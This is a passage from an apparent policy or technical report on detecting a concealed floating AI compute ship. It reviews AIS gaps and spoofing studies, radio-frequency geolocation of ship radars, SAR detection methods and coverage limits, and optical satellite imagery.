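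Past behaviour can narrow the search further. For gaps shorter than a week, Welch and colleagues put almost all fishing vessel activity within one degree, or about 110 kilometres, of the straight line between the start and end points. In the tanker's case, that strip covers about 200,000 square kilometres. *Sea-cret Agents* (Bavikadi, Shakarian and colleagues, 2025) derives rules of movement from vessels' past tracks and uses them to choose where to look. Its method found nearly all the dark vessels in tests while searching a smaller area than machine-learning methods needed.

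Both shortcuts may fail for a compute ship. It might not reappear for months, and its crew would have no reason to behave like a fishing crew. After a week, the circle it could be in is nearly a fifth the size of the world's oceans. The ship's name would then be more useful than its last position, because searchers could use it to look up the ship's length, type and owner. They could list every large merchant ship that last reported from the open ocean and has not called at a port since. The list would probably be manageable, although it would include wrecks and ships that got a new radio number when they changed flag.

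### False positions and borrowed identities

Spoofing is harder to notice than silence because the record looks complete. Sometimes a crew falsifies its own ship's position or identity. In other cases, a transmitter on land or in an aircraft can drown out the real navigation satellites with counterfeit signals, causing every ship in the area to broadcast a wrong position through no fault of its crew.

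Raymaker and colleagues searched for both kinds in the records of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They flagged a position if it implied a speed above 60 knots, lay more than 5 kilometres from where the ship's earlier motion would have taken it, or was on land. Large merchant ships rarely exceed 25 knots, so the 60-knot threshold leaves a wide margin. To exclude stray errors, they required at least 70% of a ship's positions over half an hour to be flagged.

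The study found 17,936 such episodes on 2,663 vessels, with a median length of 40 minutes. It separated the causes by checking whether other ships had the same problem at the same time and place. This gave 31 persistent zones, 22 of them judged strong cases of outside interference. Many of the false tracks formed neat circles or straight lines, and off Israel ships appeared to jump to an airport in Jordan. The median zone contained ships from 30 flag states, which makes a joint deception by their crews unlikely. An odd track on one ship while its neighbours report normally suggests either a fault or deliberate falsification.

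A ship may also seem to be in two places at once. If one radio number appears at two points 300 nautical miles apart within ten minutes, a single ship would have to travel at 1,800 knots. When reports keep alternating between two plausible tracks, two transmitters are probably using the same number, which can happen by accident. In *SeaSpoofFinder*, Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) had to discard numbers ending in six zeros or six nines because several ships use them as placeholders. Even after filtering, the tool kept flagging apparent jumps around Amsterdam that looked more like data errors than interference.

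The two studies differ on how to treat jumps that run almost exactly north–south or east–west. Winkel and colleagues discard them because a transmission error in one coordinate can produce them. Raymaker and colleagues count an event in the Gulf of Mexico on 31 December 2024, when almost 200 vessels made such jumps, as a newly discovered case of spoofing. They found the same pattern in a separate US dataset, so a fault in a single data feed is unlikely. Still, the Gulf case seems weaker than the circles in the Black Sea, which other investigators have documented.

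A false track with a believable speed passes all these tests, so exposing it takes an independent observation. If a satellite image shows empty water at the reported position of a 250-metre ship, that position is false. A shore station typically picks up ships within about 200 kilometres, so a message it receives from a ship supposedly 1,000 kilometres away is also suspect.

Sanctioned tankers have a commercial reason to spoof instead of going silent. Raymaker and colleagues point out that insurers, ports and classification societies treat long silences as a warning sign, and a tanker needs all three. A government's compute ship might need none of them, so it could go silent with fewer consequences. If it did broadcast a false position, it might claim to be lying at anchor. Searchers could not then rely on Raymaker and colleagues' method, because it removes vessels that stay within half a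 kilometre.

### Locating a ship by its radar

A ship with its AIS off usually still transmits radar pulses, because its crew uses navigation radar to avoid other vessels. SatNews (2020) reports that commercial ships of 300 gross tonnage or more must carry an X-band radar, which works at about 9 gigahertz. The largest ships also have an S-band radar, at about 3 gigahertz. Satellites can pick up these pulses at night and through cloud.

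One way to locate the source of a signal is to measure the direction it arrives from. The satellite's position is known, so a line drawn from it in that direction meets the sea at the ship. From 600 kilometres directly overhead, an error of one degree moves the calculated position by about 10 kilometres, and by more if the ship is closer to the horizon. The Norwegian defence research institute FFI designed a detector of this type for a small satellite. FFI's *NorSat-3 Ship Surveillance with a Navigation Radar Detector* (2021) set the requirement that half of all positions should fall within 10 kilometres of the ship. Combining several measurements from the same pass improves the accuracy.

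A group of satellites can instead locate a ship by comparing the signals they receive. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so if a pulse reaches one satellite a microsecond before another, the ship is 300 metres closer to the first. All the points on the sea that fit this difference form a curve. The satellites' motion also shifts the frequency each one receives by an amount that depends on where the ship is, which gives a second curve. The ship is where the curves cross. The American company HawkEye 360 (2019) lists both techniques for its satellite clusters.

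Satellite phones transmit in the L band, mostly around 1.6 gigahertz. HawkEye 360 covers this band, and so does Vindlér, another American satellite system, according to SNC's *Vindlér® Features & Benefits*. But a phone's signal is much weaker than a radar's and is sent only some of the time, so accuracy figures for radar should not be applied to phones. The phone company may be a better source, since its network needs to have a phone's rough location to connect a call.

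Unseenlabs sells a service that locates ships by their radar signals. In an outside test for ESA, Díez-García (2023), in *Technical Note on Quality Assessment for BRO*, compared the service's detections with AIS positions. The median error was about 2.5 kilometres, and the mean was 5.4 kilometres because a minority of positions were more than 10 kilometres off. ESA's description of the service says its accuracy can reach 1 kilometre, which looks like a good result rather than a typical one.

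The test also measured the share of ships visible on AIS that had a matching radar detection, leaving out moored ships and those below about 500 tonnes. The table combines the results of 13 of the 14 passes. In the remaining pass, near Okinawa, 63% of the ships had a match.

| Waters | Passes | Ships on AIS | Share with a radar detection | Radar detections without AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 5 | 1,372 | 73% | 310 |
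| Coast | 5 | 7,014 | 53% | 420 |
| River mouths | 3 | 10,308 | 36% | 70 |

Díez-García attributes many of the misses to ships that had no radar or were not using it, so the satellites may perform better than these shares suggest. However, the test accepted matches up to 30 kilometres apart, and in crowded waters some of these matches probably paired two different ships. Unseenlabs also supplied the AIS data used for comparison.

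Unseenlabs said its satellites passed every two to three hours, but the average interval was more than six hours over the East China Sea and more than eight near Greenland. The company explained that it had given some areas priority over others. It had nine satellites then, and in 2026 it expected to reach 20 with its next launch, so intervals should now be shorter where a customer asks for coverage.

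The company also publishes its own successes. Unseenlabs' *Case of Chinese Coast Guard Vessel Near Spratly Islands* reports 25,593 radio positions in the South China Sea, about 7% of them from vessels not reporting on AIS. It also reports that the company tracked one coast guard ship continuously after the ship stopped reporting on AIS. Because the satellites pass only every few hours, "continuously" must mean a series of separate positions.

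### Pairing radio detections with AIS tracks

A radar pulse doesn't contain the ship's name, so analysts usually check whether any AIS track passes close to the detection at about the same time. If none does, the detection may come from a dark vessel. The pulse's frequency, length and repetition rate can help an analyst recognise the same radar later, but ships with the same radar model may look alike.

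Grimm and colleagues compared several ways of matching radio detections to ship tracks. Companies do not release their radio data, so the team made artificial detections. They took 5,000 stretches of real cargo ship tracks from the US coast, chose moments three to four hours apart, and shifted the ships' positions by a random error averaging 1 kilometre. This produced 17,081 detections for which they knew the correct track. For 10,903 of them, only one track was near enough to be considered, so the match was trivial. The rest had two to nine candidate tracks.

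A simple rule matched tracks to detections more accurately than the elaborate statistical model the team had designed. The rule divides a track's distance from the detection by 6 kilometres, divides the time difference by three hours, adds the two, and picks the track with the lowest total. For example, a ship that passed 1 kilometre away an hour and a half earlier scores 0.67, while one that was 2 kilometres away at the moment of detection scores 0.33 and is the better match. In the cases with several candidate tracks, this rule chose correctly 90% of the time, compared with 86% for the best version of the model, 63% for distance alone and 41% for guessing.

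The team also removed a fifth of the ships from the AIS data to imitate dark vessels. For 70% of the detections of these ships, no remaining track was close enough to cause confusion, but the others could be mistaken for a neighbour. In these harder cases, the simple rule gives a randomly chosen true match a better score than a randomly chosen dark detection about 90% of the time.

Matching real data would be harder, because the simulation had no missed detections or false alarms and its typical error was less than half of what Díez-García measured. With larger errors, more wrong tracks become plausible and some right ones fall outside the 6-kilometre limit. Grimm and colleagues also removed slow and stationary ships, so the results are weak evidence about a compute ship at anchor. In the open ocean, there are fewer nearby ships to confuse with one another, and a radar signal far from every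 AIS track would stand out.

### A ship that transmits nothing

Searchers can't locate a ship by radio if it turns off AIS, radar and every other transmitter, but they can still find it in images or listen for it under water. *Sea-Scan* (2026) uses optical-fibre cables on the seabed as a line of microphones. It detected 97.8% of vessels with a false-trigger rate of 1.98%, and found 42 possible dark vessels in periods when AIS showed no vessels. A compute ship would make noise constantly because its generators never stop, but this method works only near a suitable cable.

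Radio silence is also dangerous for the crew. They can still receive navigation signals, weather forecasts and other ships' AIS messages, but without radar they could miss a small boat or a ship with its own AIS off, especially in fog. Other crews would see a large unlabelled echo on their radar and might report it. The silent ship could not consult a doctor or call for help with a fire without revealing itself. It would also have to stop its LRIT reports, which its flag state would notice unless it was hiding the ship. A cluster could train models for months without transmitting, but it could not serve users.

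Even a crew that accepts these risks might switch on the radar in bad weather or when another ship comes close. Suppose it does so for one hour a day at unpredictable times, while satellites pass every six hours and detect 73% of the ships they should. The chance of a detection is then about 12% on any day and 98% over a month. These figures assume that someone has directed the satellites to watch that patch of sea. A detection would also be only an unidentified radar signal, which an analyst would still have to connect to a ship.

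## Finding ships with radar satellites

A crew can turn off every transmitter on a ship, but the hull still reflects radar. Radar satellites can therefore find silent ships, by day or night and through cloud. They very reliably detect ships as large as a compute ship would probably be, if they image the right place. However, the civilian satellites whose data is free don't image most of the open ocean.

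### How radar makes an image of the sea

Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) sends microwave pulses down to one side of the satellite's path and records the echoes. An echo's delay gives the distance to whatever reflected it. Position along the path is harder to measure because the beam spreads out. The European Sentinel-1 satellites, whose images are free, orbit about 700 kilometres up and use a wavelength of 5.5 centimetres. Their antennas are about 12 metres long, so the beam is about 4 kilometres wide when it reaches the sea, and a single pulse cannot separate two ships 2 kilometres apart along the path.

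The satellite's motion solves this. It receives echoes from the same ship at many points along its path, and a computer combines them as if they had arrived at one antenna several kilometres long. In the mode used for most coastal waters, this gives a resolution of 5 by 20 metres, according to *Sentinel-1 Mission Status* (Miranda, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026). The standard image products average the data to a resolution of about 20 metres.

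Calm water looks dark in a radar image because the pulses arrive at a slant and the smooth surface reflects them away from the satellite. A ship's steel walls are at right angles to its decks and to the water, so a pulse that bounces off a wall and either a deck or the water returns the way it came. A small metal boat can therefore show up even if it is shorter than a pixel. The satellites can also separately record the part of the echo whose vibration has turned from vertical to horizontal. Ships stand out best in this part of the echo because their complicated structure turns much more of the signal than the sea's surface, which turns very little.

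The software that forms the radar image treats everything in the scene as stationary, so it places anchored ships correctly but puts moving ships in slightly the wrong place. A ship sailing at 15 knots straight towards the satellite's track appears about half a kilometre from its true position.

### The detection rule

Many detection programs use a rule called the constant false alarm rate (CFAR) method. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, applied it to the world's coastal waters. Half of the team worked at Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit organisation that maps activity at sea. Their version works as follows:

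1. Take one pixel and draw a small square and a larger square around it.
2. Ignore the small square, which may contain the rest of the ship. In the ring between the two squares, calculate the mean brightness μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures how much the brightness varies.
3. Flag the pixel if its own brightness *x* is greater than μ + *n*σ, where *n* is a fixed number.
4. Move to the next pixel and repeat.

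The table applies the rule with *n* = 20 and invented brightness values. The boat's brightest pixel measures 60 and the large ship's measures 500.

| Surroundings | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | Boat (60) | Ship (500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm sea | 10 | 2 | 50 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Rough sea | 30 | 8 | 190 | Missed | Flagged |
| Calm sea, but an equally bright ship fills 1% of the ring | 15 | 49 | 990 | Missed | Missed |

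Rough water raises the threshold enough to hide the boat but not the ship. A bright object nearby raises it more, because a few very bright pixels in the ring greatly increase the standard deviation. Two large ships close together can therefore both go undetected, even though a person looking at the image would easily see them.

The threshold has to be high because each image contains about 700 million pixels. If one pixel of open sea in a million passed the test by chance, every image would produce hundreds of false detections. Paolo and colleagues used values of *n* from 14 to 24, depending on the satellite and the period, because the statistics of the images changed over the years. They tuned these values to find 60% of vessels 15 to 20 metres long.

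The paper gives the width of the larger square as 600 pixels in one passage and 600 metres in another. At 10 metres per pixel, the first is ten times the second. The figure in metres fits better with the finding that the method misses more ships when they are less than a kilometre apart. If the figures were in pixels, the ring would start a kilometre from the ship and exclude ships closer than that.

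A neural network then analysed a small tile of the image around each detection. It classified whether the detection was a real object, with 97.5% accuracy on test data, and estimated the object's length, with a typical error of 22 metres.

### What the survey of 2017 to 2021 found

Paolo and colleagues processed 2 petabytes of satellite images, including about 750,000 radar scenes, and compared the ships in them with 53 billion AIS positions. They detected vessels 23.1 million times. By dividing the number of detections at each place by the number of satellite passes, they estimated that about 63,300 detectable vessels were in the study area at any moment. Between 42% and 49% of these were fishing vessels.

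Between 72 and 76% of the industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public AIS data, compared with 21 to 30% of other vessels, such as freighters, tankers and passenger ships. Earlier public maps had missed the densest fishing in the world from 2017 to 2019, which took place west of the Korean Peninsula at about 40 vessels per 1,000 square kilometres. Fishing there fell by 85% when North Korea closed its borders during the COVID-19 pandemic.

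The figure for non-fishing vessels matters more to someone looking for a compute ship. The survey found about 30,000 untracked vessels at any moment, of which 23 to 37%, or roughly 7,000 to 11,000, were not fishing vessels. The range depends on how the team calibrated its model. Most of these ships were in Asian waters where satellites receive AIS poorly, so many were probably broadcasting normally. On the other continents, less than 20% of non-fishing vessels were untracked. An investigator who treated every unmatched radar detection as suspicious would have thousands of innocent ships to check.

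The labels "fishing" and "non-fishing" also give limited information about a ship. At this resolution, a trawler and a small freighter look much the same, so the model based its label on the object's length and on maps of its surroundings, including water depth, distance from port, temperature and usual traffic. The label was right 90.5% of the time on test data, but a ship with an unusual purpose would get the label that suits its length and location.

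Recall is the share of ships present that the method detects. To measure it, the team looked for ships whose AIS position was known within two minutes of the image and counted how many the radar method had found.

| Length of ship | Share detected |
|---|---|
| 15 to 20 m | About 60% |
| 25 m | More than 70% |
| 25 to 50 m | About 80% |
| More than 50 m | More than 90% in the main text, more than 95% in the methods section |

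The paper does not explain why it gives two figures for ships over 50 metres, but the difference hardly matters here. Even with a 90% detection rate, a ship has only a 1% chance of being missed in two separate images, if the misses are independent. They may not be, since a ship in a crowded anchorage could be missed each time for the same reason. The test used only ships that were broadcasting, but the result should hold for dark ships of the same size and material, because switching off AIS doesn't change how a hull reflects radar. False detections were a smaller concern, at no more than about 2% of the total.

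Global Fishing Watch has kept the survey going. Anyone can download its radar detections from 2017 to five days ago, according to its *Vessel Detections Dataset from Sentinel-1 SAR*. It has also added detections from optical satellites, which find about three times as many vessels, including many small boats near the shore. Its annual summary, *In landmark year for ocean transparency*, reports 45 million vessel detections for 2025 and 291 million square kilometres of ocean monitored by satellite images, about four-fifths of the ocean's area. The area figure can't mean that most of the ocean was watched regularly, because Global Fishing Watch's *Data Caveats* still warns that Sentinel-1 doesn't sample most of the open ocean.

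### How much of the ocean the free satellites cover

The 2017 to 2021 survey covered a little over 15% of the ocean, mainly along the coasts. More than three-quarters of industrial activity at sea takes place there, so the survey gives a good picture of fishing and trade. It provides little information about ships that have sailed a thousand kilometres offshore and stopped.

Sentinel-1 currently consists of two satellites, Sentinel-1C and Sentinel-1D. Sentinel-1B failed in December 2021, which left only Sentinel-1A. Sentinel-1C launched in December 2024 and Sentinel-1D in November 2025, and Sentinel-1A retired on 29 June 2026, according to ESA's *Sentinel-1 orbital reconfiguration dates* (2026). Each satellite repeats its track every 12 days, so the pair's revisit time (the interval between images of the same place) is six days. The satellites image some places more often because neighbouring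 tracks overlap, and others less often because ESA has other priorities.

A ship that stayed in regularly covered waters for six months would appear in about 30 images. Searchers would almost certainly detect it, but they would still have to identify it. A ship that only passes through is much easier to miss. At 12 knots, it crosses a coastal belt 200 nautical miles wide in about 17 hours. Even if the satellites imaged the whole belt every six days, they would have only about a 12% chance of imaging the ship on its way out.

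Farther offshore, Sentinel-1 normally switches to its wave mode, which according to ESA takes one image of 20 by 20 kilometres for every 100 kilometres the satellite travels. The coastal mode images a strip 250 kilometres wide, so the wave mode covers only 1.6% as much sea. It also records only one polarisation, usually the one in which the sea is brighter and ships stand out less. Global Fishing Watch's detections come from the coastal mode, so they don't include ships in these small images.

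ESA could image the whole ocean in perhaps a week if its two radar satellites did nothing else. Each satellite can run its most data-intensive modes for 30 minutes in every orbit of about 99 minutes. In that time it could image a strip about 12,000 kilometres long and 250 wide, or 3 million square kilometres. Over a day, the pair could image almost 90 million square kilometres. The ocean covers about 360 million, so the estimate of a week allows for overlap between strips. A mode with a 400-kilometre strip would be faster, and its resolution of 20 by 40 metres is enough to detect a ship 180 metres long.

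This is a rough calculation, and ESA would have to give up measurements of land and ice that many governments rely on. Still, the calculation shows that the gap in open-ocean coverage comes mostly from how ESA chooses to use the satellites. Parties to an AI agreement could ask for occasional sweeps of particular ocean regions. Global Fishing Watch's radar pipeline now covers about 6.5 million square kilometres of sea a day, judging by percentages in its *Ocean-Land Mask Update in our Synthetic Aperture Radar Data Pipeline Solved* (2026). That is less than 2% of the ocean, and mostly the same coastal waters each time.

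The new satellites also carry AIS receivers. Collecting AIS messages at the same moment as a radar image would make it much easier to tell which ships are dark, because analysts would not have to estimate where a ship was between messages. Miranda and colleagues report that the receivers have so far collected data only around Europe and Africa.

### What commercial and military radar adds

Commercial radar satellites can image the places a customer requests. The largest operator is ICEYE, a Finnish company that had launched 76 of them by July 2026, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *ICEYE launches four new satellites aboard Transporter 17* (2026). Some of these belong to governments, and some of the older ones have probably stopped working. The newest can show details as small as 16 centimetres.

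Images this detailed cover little area. One ICEYE mode with a resolution of 1 metre covers a square 5 kilometres wide, and another covers one 15 kilometres wide, according to eoPortal's *ICEYE Microsatellites Constellation*. Covering the 1.4 million square kilometres that a 15-knot ship could reach in a day would take about 6,200 of the larger images. ICEYE's other modes cover more sea in less detail. A searcher would normally use the sharpest modes only after getting a position some other way.

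| Radar mode | Area covered | Resolution | Best use in a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-1, coastal mode | Strip 250 km wide | 5 × 20 m | Routine detection near coasts |
| Sentinel-1, extra-wide mode | Strip 400 km wide | 20 × 40 m | Sweeps for large ships |
| Sentinel-1, wave mode | 20 km squares, 100 km apart | 5 m | Occasional chance detections |
| ICEYE, larger 1 m mode | 15 km square | 1 m | A closer look at a suspected ship |
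| ICEYE, smaller 1 m mode | 5 km square | 1 m | A closer look at a suspected ship |

The radio and radar methods therefore work well together. A position obtained by detecting a ship's navigation radar is typically accurate to a few kilometres, so one 15-kilometre radar satellite image would usually contain the ship if it had not moved far. The image would show the ship's length and width, and probably its deck equipment and any vessel alongside.

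It is less clear how soon such an image could be taken. ESA gives an average revisit time of 20 hours at the equator for ICEYE's satellites, but this seems to describe an earlier, smaller constellation. Via Satellite (2026) describes three cases in which ICEYE tracked vessels in the dark or under cloud, including a Russian missile submarine leaving port and a tanker taking on sanctioned oil from another ship. ICEYE supplied these cases itself, so they show what its satellites can do when operators know where to look, but not how often they succeed.

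Researchers have also used commercial and national radar far from land. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite* (Kroodsma 2022) used the Canadian satellite RADARSAT-2 to look for tuna boats. Global Fishing Watch says in *Dark Vessels* that it uses commercial radar where free coverage is inadequate or it needs more detail. Cost is therefore probably the main obstacle to regular open-ocean searches.

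Armed forces are buying radar satellites. Janes (2025) lists programmes for Poland and Portugal, and one of the satellites ICEYE launched in July 2026 was the third for the Finnish Defence Forces. These governments can direct their satellites without disclosing where they are looking. Larger military powers presumably have more capable systems, but they do not publish their coverage or the share of ships they detect. A government might therefore be able to find a compute ship that no public source shows, but if it found none, outsiders would find it hard to judge whether that was evidence that no such ship existed.

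### Why a moored barge would appear as a structure

A program that looks for ships must distinguish them from oil platforms and wind turbines, which are also bright steel objects in dark water. Paolo and colleagues did this by combining all radar images of a place over six months and taking the median, or middle, brightness of each pixel.

Suppose a patch of sea has 30 images in six months. A passing ship may brighten the patch in one of them, but the middle value of the 30 is still that of ordinary sea, so the ship doesn't appear in the combined image. A platform brightens the patch in all 30, so it remains. Combining the images also reduces the noise from waves. The team then applied the CFAR rule again, with smaller squares so that neighbouring turbines would not hide one another.

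A barge moored in one spot would appear in the combined image as a new structure, like a platform, once it had been there for more than half of a six-month window, or just over three months. The team made a new combined image every month and discarded objects that appeared in only one, so the barge would have to stay for about four months to enter the record. Global Fishing Watch publishes this data up to three months before the present, so the public might first see the barge four to seven months after it arrived.

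That could be too late, because a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach even the highest training limit in the draft agreements in about five months. But searchers don't need to wait for the median. If a bright object appears at the same point in three successive Sentinel-1 images, they know after 12 days that something may have stopped there and can order a sharper image.

A ship at anchor is harder to find than a moored barge. On a single anchor it swings with the wind and tide, so its echo can move by hundreds of metres between images and might never brighten the same patch in more than half of them. Paolo and colleagues also removed objects that appeared repeatedly in one place from their vessel data, and they note that this removed vessels anchored for a long time. A compute ship that stayed at anchor for months might therefore be missing from the map of vessels without showing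 up clearly on the map of structures. Anyone looking for one should use the unfiltered detections as well as both maps.

Another neural network used radar and optical images together to sort the structures into wind, oil, other structures and noise, with 98.9% accuracy. It had no category for a moored ship or a data centre. Global Fishing Watch likewise labels structures in its public data mainly as oil, wind, unknown or noise, so a compute barge would most likely be "unknown", or "oil" if it resembled a production vessel. Investigators could compare new entries under both labels with drilling and construction permits. At the end of 2021, there were about 28,000 structures worldwide, of which 14%, or around 3,900, were piers, bridges, fish farms and other objects outside the main oil and wind areas. Only a fraction of such objects are new in any month, so investigators would have a short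 list to check.

The maps leave out everything within a kilometre of the shore, because rocks and inaccurate coastlines produce too many false detections. This is a serious gap here, since companies plan to put nearly all their floating data centres at piers, in ports or on rivers. Detection near land is also sensitive to the coastline map used. When Global Fishing Watch switched to a new one in March 2026, it gained 2.1 to 2.9% of its vessel detections and lost 1.7 to 2.1%, mostly close to shore. It is now using more sensors and a new detection method to rebuild its data on structures. For a barge at a pier, optical images and local records are likely to remain more useful than this kind of radar map.

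### From the xView3 competition to estimates of tonnage

In 2021, Global Fishing Watch and the US Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology to the American military, held a competition called xView3 to improve ship detection. *xView3-SAR* (Paolo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes the data and results. The collection contained 991 Sentinel-1 images with 243,018 labelled objects. The organisers released most of it and kept the rest for the final test. The labels came from AIS records, human analysts or both. More than 2,000 people took part. The rules required programs to process a full image in under 15 minutes on one graphics processor, so that the winning ones would be affordable for fisheries agencies.

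The organisers scored detection using F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of detections that are real. A perfect program scores 1. The winner scored 0.77, the same as a program with 80% precision and 74% recall would, while the organisers' simple example program scored 0.43. Within 2 kilometres of the shore, the winner scored only 0.53, and every leading program did badly. The winner was much better at telling vessels from fixed structures (0.94), but its length estimates were off by about 30% on average.

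These scores are lower than the 95% recall in the later survey, but the tasks were different. Most of the vessels in the competition were shorter than 40 metres, and the score included waters near the coast, where detection is harder. The results are now five years old and are a poor guide to how well a current program would detect a 180-metre tanker in open water. The competition did lead to working tools. Ai2, an American research institute, came fourth, and its *Machine Learning Model* describes the detector behind its ship-tracking service, Skylight, which reports the position and estimated length of vessels in Sentinel-1 images.

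Estimating a ship's tonnage from radar images could also show whether the law requires the ship to carry AIS. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for doing this, trained on several collections because no public set of radar images includes reliable tonnages for enough ships. A neural network first finds each ship and estimates its length, width and type. The system then looks up the most similar ships in a table of known vessels and estimates the tonnage from theirs.

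The second step had an average error of 21% when given the true dimensions and type. The error ranged from about 4% for bulk carriers, which are built to similar proportions, to more than 25% for general cargo ships and fishing vessels. When the dimensions came from radar images with 10-metre pixels, the average error in tonnage rose to 58%. Length and width were each off by about 18% on average, and these errors compound because tonnage measures volume. If a ship is 18% longer, wider and taller than assumed, its volume is 64% greater.

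Even a tonnage estimate that is 58% too low would show that a large ship is legally required to carry AIS. A 180-metre product tanker, for example, measures about 30,000 gross tonnage, a hundred times the lowest limit for AIS. The method is more useful for vessels around 40 metres long, where a small error can change whether AIS is required.

Tonnage would help less in identifying a compute ship, because estimates this rough rule out few of the thousands of merchant ships of similar length. Converting an old tanker also barely changes its outside dimensions. Sharper images help more, but at a resolution of 0.5 to 3 metres the average error was still about 8% for length and 12% for width. For a 180-metre ship, the length error would be about 14 metres.

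### Where radar detection fails

Rough water hides mainly small vessels. Waves reflect more of the radar signal back to the satellite, which raises the detection threshold. Paolo and colleagues found that this matters especially for vessels under 25 metres. Ships are easier to detect when the radar views the sea from a low angle, because the water looks darker, and when they lie broadside to the beam, because they look brighter. A large steel ship should exceed the threshold in nearly all conditions, so its owner could not count on bad weather to hide it.

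Crowded anchorages are a more realistic problem. Off a major port, dozens of large ships may wait within a few kilometres of one another, and each one raises the detection threshold for its neighbours. An analyst who expects this can count the ships by eye or use a program that recognises shapes instead of the CFAR rule. But detecting the right ship would not distinguish it from the many similar ones around it.

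Ships moored side by side may appear as a single object in a Sentinel-1 image, because a resolution of 20 metres is too coarse to show a gap of a few metres between two hulls, and their bright echoes overlap. A compute ship with a powership or a refuelling vessel alongside might therefore look like one unusually wide ship. An image with 1-metre resolution would normally show both hulls, so it's worth taking one of any object that seems too wide for its length.

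Strong reflectors can also cause false detections. Because a radar samples its echoes at intervals, a bright object can create a fainter copy, or "ghost", several kilometres away along the satellite's path. Usually only objects longer than 100 metres produce ghosts. The distance is predictable, so Paolo and colleagues searched for pairs of detections with that spacing and removed the dimmer one. This excluded about 120,000 detections, or 0.5% of the total. Occasionally the dimmer detection may have been a real ship that happened to be at that distance, but a moving ship would not still be there in the next image.

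Sea ice also causes false detections, so the survey left out much of the Arctic and Antarctic. Military jammers and other radio transmitters can spoil images too. Miranda and colleagues report that new processing cut the share of contaminated Sentinel-1 data from 20% to less than 1%, but that persistent jamming still affects some areas and has increased in sensitive ones. Jamming strong enough to hide a ship would draw attention to the area because it visibly damages the image.

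## Optical, night-light and heat images

A radar image shows that a large steel ship is present, but usually not what kind of ship it is. Sharp daylight images can show the type of ship. Night images cover the whole ocean but pick up only ships with bright lights. Heat images might reveal a ship that runs its engines hard without moving. Clouds interfere with daylight, night and heat images to some degree, so radar is still more dependable for detecting a large ship.

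*Satellite Imagery and AI* (Beukema, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) gives most of the figures for the free satellites in this table. The team's software finds ships for Skylight, Ai2's tracking service.

| Satellites | What they record | Pixel size | How often they image a place | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | Daylight | 10 m | Every 5 days, land and coastal waters only | Free |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | Daylight and heat | 15–30 m; 100 m for heat | Every 8 days, mostly land and coasts | Free |
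| Three US satellites with the VIIRS sensor | Lights at night | 750 m | Every night, whole ocean | Free |
| PlanetScope | Daylight | 3 m | Almost daily over land and many coasts | Paid |
| SPOT | Daylight | 1.5 m | Daily in a service announced in October 2026 | Undisclosed |
| SkySat | Daylight | 0.72 m | On request | Paid |
| HotSat-2 | Heat | 3.5 m | On request | Paid |

### What daylight images show at each resolution

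A tanker 180 metres long and 32 metres wide covers about 18 by 3 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image, which is enough to detect it, estimate its length and see whether it has a wake. Beukema and colleagues trained a neural network to do this on 43,102 vessels that maritime experts had marked in Sentinel-2 images. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.81, about the same as their radar detector's 0.83, although the two were tested on different images. Whitecaps, small icebergs, rocks and floating seaweed cause most of the false detections. The network does worse on small vessels, so its overall score probably understates how well it finds a 180-metre ship.

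Daylight images also show wooden and fibreglass boats, which radar has trouble finding, as Global Fishing Watch's *An AI Breakthrough in Ocean Monitoring* explains. That hardly matters for a compute ship, because radar would detect its steel hull anyway. More usefully, each detection comes with an image and estimates of the vessel's size, speed and direction, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Expanded Vessel Detections with Sentinel-2 Optical Imagery*. An investigator can therefore check by eye whether an unmatched detection is a ship and whether it is moving.

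Skylight deletes detections at the positions of known marine structures to reduce false alarms. If a moored compute barge were listed in a catalogue of these structures, it would be missing from Skylight's ship detections, so investigators should also check the catalogue.

Recognising the type of ship takes sharper images. Intelligence analysts rate images from 0 to 9 by what they can make out in them. The Federation of American Scientists' *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* lists example tasks, and IEEE's *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* (2022) gives the resolution for each level. At a resolution of 2.5 to 4.5 metres, an analyst can tell a merchant ship in port from a cruiser and can detect a helipad. Seeing the vents on a van takes a resolution of 0.2 to 0.4 metres. The table applies these levels to the 180-metre tanker, and its last column is partly a judgement.

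| Pixel size | Pixels covered by the ship | What an analyst could probably see |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 18 × 3 | A ship, its rough length, its wake |
| 3 m | 60 × 11 | Merchant ship or warship, position of the crew quarters, a helipad |
| 1.5 m | 120 × 21 | Tanker or bulk carrier, cranes, hatches, a second ship alongside |
| 0.72 m | 250 × 44 | Single containers on deck, the outline of the funnel |
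| 0.3 m | 600 × 107 | Vents, smaller pipes, separate exhausts |

Optical images mainly add a view of a ship's deck layout. A tanker has pipes running along its deck, a bulk carrier has a row of large hatches, and a car carrier looks like a plain slab. If a ship built as a tanker now has rows of containers on deck and several large new exhausts, someone has converted it. The containers might hold batteries to smooth out a cluster's power demand, but they might also be ordinary cargo. Comparing the image with an older one of the same ship makes such changes much easier to notice.

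Even the sharpest commercial satellite images, with pixels about 30 centimetres across, can't show a ship's IMO number. International rules require the figures on the hull to be at least 20 centimetres high, and a figure of that minimum height is smaller than one pixel. Someone would have to read the number from a low-flying aircraft or another ship.

### Cloud and commercial coverage

Clouds cover around 70% of the ocean at any time. The Sentinel-2 satellites photograph a coastal anchorage six times a month. If each image has a 30% chance of being clear, there is an 88% chance of getting at least one clear image in a month, and about 11 of the 36 images taken over six months would be clear. The chance is lower on coasts that stay under cloud for weeks. Sentinel-2 does not routinely photograph the open ocean.

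Daily images shorten the wait for a clear view. If each has the same 30% chance of being clear, a week of daily images has a 92% chance of including at least one clear image. Schuler (2026), in *Kpler Expands 'Dark Fleet' Tracking With Airbus Satellite Deal*, reports that the shipping data company Kpler agreed on 20 October to add daily images from Airbus's SPOT satellites to its AIS records. The images have a resolution of 1.5 metres and cover a strip 60 kilometres wide, and software will search them for ships at sea and in port.

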